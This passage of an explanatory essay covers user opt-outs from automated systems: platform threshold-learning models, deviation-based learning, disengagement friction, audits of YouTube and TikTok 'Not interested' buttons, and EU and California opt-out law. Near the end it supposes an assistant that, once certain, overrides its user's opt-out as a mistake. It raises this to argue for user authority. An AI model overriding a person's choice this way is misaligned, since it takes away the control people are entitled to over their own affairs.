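The platform also has more reason to learn users' thresholds if they can complain without leaving. In a second version of the model, when the platform exceeds a user's threshold, she stays with probability p. The platform earns nothing from her at that step but learns that she is unhappy. Under the best policy, the platform then searches for her threshold, going higher after a success and lower after a complaint, but stops before it finds the exact value. With p = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, a user who would tolerate a level of 0.9 never sees one close to that. Even if nobody leaves, a more precise estimate eventually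 isn't worth the risk of losing another step's reward.

The best policy is cautious at first only if users are likely to leave and the platform is patient. If users are likely to stay and complain, the best policy starts above the best fixed level. Vetoes and corrections are such complaints, so a company might take more risks after adding them to its assistant. Users may also stay because they have nowhere else to go, and the model treats them the same as users who are willing to give feedback.

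The model includes only the platform's earnings. An assistant that shared the user's reward would do better if a user harmed by its policy left. Learning the distribution of thresholds can also harm users. In simulations with 2,000 users, the most successful strategy first found the exact thresholds of 110 of them, which in practice would mean raising the level until each of them left.

### Advice that nobody questions

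A system can also stop learning from users who stay, if they follow its advice without question. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app that has current traffic data but is used by local drivers who know the roads. Locals may avoid a dangerous road, and the app may then recommend it because it is empty. If local drivers ignore the advice, the app can infer that something is wrong with its map before anyone has an accident.

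In their model, the app recommends one of two routes, and the first is worth xθ + z more than the second. The app and the driver both know x, which describes the trip. Only drivers know θ, which describes the roads, and only the app knows z, the current traffic. After each trip, the app may be able to narrow the range of values that θ could have. If it always recommends the route that looks better, then once the width of this range, w, is small, the chance that the next driver's choice narrows it is at most

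exp(−C / w)

for some constant C. If C were 1, at most one driver in 148 would teach the app anything when w is 0.2, and at most one in 22,000 when w is 0.1. The app's advice is by then good enough that drivers trust it over their own knowledge, so its remaining errors last a very long time.

Komiyama and Noda solve this by adding a third message, which tells the driver that the two routes look about equally good. Her choice then shows whether θ is above or below the app's estimate, which can cut the range roughly in half. The average loss per driver is roughly proportional to w², and it takes a number of drivers proportional to 1/w before the range shrinks substantially, so the loss over that period is proportional to w. The range then shrinks by at least a sixth, so the total loss is proportional to at most

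w · (1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + …) = 6w

no matter how many drivers use the app. In one simulation, the third message reduced the total loss by 99%.

The drivers can ignore a recommendation but can't delete the app, so the model doesn't cover opt-outs directly. But it suggests how an assistant could learn enough to avoid some of them. On Friday, the assistant could decline the routine meetings and tell the user that it isn't sure about the client call. It could then learn from whatever she does with the call. If she opts out of the assistant's decisions about client calls, it could still learn this way as long as she lets it see her calendar.

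### Users who might come back

Many people who stop using a service return later. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) includes this in a model of an app that chooses content to maximise its revenue. A current user continues with probability f, which rises with her satisfaction so far. A user who has left returns with probability (1 − c) · f, where c measures friction, or how much harder it is to return than to stay.

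In one of their examples, dissatisfied users quit, moderately satisfied ones continue 60% of the time, and enthusiastic ones continue 99% of the time. The app normally earns 1 per visit, and its discount factor is 0.9. Suppose that it can make a moderately satisfied user enthusiastic by giving up 3.8 in revenue once, or earn an extra 3.8 once by showing her content that makes her quit. Its total expected revenue is then:

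| What the app does | Returning is as easy as staying (c = 0) | Nobody returns (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her moderately satisfied | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Makes her enthusiastic | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Earns the extra 3.8 and loses her | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If users who leave can easily return, the app does best by keeping users moderately satisfied. If those who leave never return, it does best by making users enthusiastic. The app earns less in the second case, but users are better off. Calvano and colleagues show that friction has this effect only when users are already fairly likely to keep using the app. Their result is theoretical, and real companies may not plan so carefully.

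By the same logic, opt-outs put less pressure on a company if most people who opt out soon return. But making it hard to return would hurt those who had changed their minds. Calvano and colleagues note that an app that can send notifications may face less friction. Banning notifications to people who have opted out might therefore keep some pressure on the company while leaving those people free to return.

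### Do refusal buttons work?

A refusal button may do much less than its label suggests. In 2022, the non-profit Mozilla Foundation published *Does this button work?*, an audit of YouTube's controls using data from 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own controls, which the researchers had assigned at random. According to the audit, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, meaning videos similar to one the volunteer had rejected. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

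*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), a second audit, found a much larger effect for "Not interested". It used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. No control significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations shown beside a video.

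These results are compatible because the two audits tested different user behavior. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whichever videos they chose and otherwise used YouTube normally, so they may have kept watching similar videos. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected a single topic and did nothing to suggest continued interest in it. A persistent user can probably get closer to 88%, but someone who presses the button once shouldn't expect that.

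The user also has to know that the button exists. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is about 46% of everyone surveyed.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok by copying one account's viewing history to several others and then treating each copy differently. In an initial test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history. However, the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

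The researchers then ran fifteen longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos, some of the accounts that had been skipping or rejecting a topic began to watch it again. For accounts that had only skipped the topic, it returned in all five cooking tests, four of the five fitness tests and two of the five betting tests. It also returned for some accounts that had used "Not Interested", but less often.

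TikTok seems to treat "Not Interested" as evidence about a user's tastes, which later evidence can outweigh. That is how the feed should work for someone who has changed her mind, but it could harm someone trying to give up gambling who watches one betting video in a weak moment. An opt-out should hold until the user withdraws it, whatever she watches in the meantime.

### Legal rights to opt out

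Some laws give people a right to refuse an automated policy. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests. Legal scholars disagree about whether this requirement covers advertising. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) finds no such requirement for ads, while *The EU Digital Services Act* argues that ads are covered because platforms also use recommender systems to choose them.

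The Act also requires independent audits, but these may not show whether the option works. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, which mostly check whether a control exists and works as documented at one moment. The paper recommends simulating users and observing how the system responds. For Article 38, an auditor could turn off profiling on two accounts with very different histories and check whether their feeds still differ.

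Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of the conditions under which such decisions are allowed.

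California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use it for these decisions must generally let people opt out, although they can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

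Article 22 applies however confident the system is. A lender that relies on the contract exception can't deny an applicant human review because its model is 99% sure about her. An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain can't provide this protection, since it has no reason to defer once it is certain. If the Friday assistant had the final say, it would reject its user's opt-out as a mistake that loses her 1 a week. A right to opt out leaves that decision to her, much as a duty to stop when told does for a single plan.

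The usual justification for a right to opt out is that people should have authority over their own affairs, even if a machine would manage them better. If the assistant's policy really is worth +1 a week to the user, she loses by opting out, but she is entitled to make that choice. A good model of her reward would include the value she places on being in charge. The right protects her even if the model leaves this out, as it may also leave out a preference for being obeyed.

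California's rules follow this principle only in part. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology solely to assess how well applicants would perform, in order to decide whom to hire or admit, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. These applicants can't opt out just because they would rather have a person decide.

None of these three laws is likely to help the user on Friday. Her assistant isn't a very large platform's recommender system, and cancelling a client call probably isn't a significant enough decision for the other two to apply. She has to rely on whatever opt-out the developer provides, or stop using the assistant.
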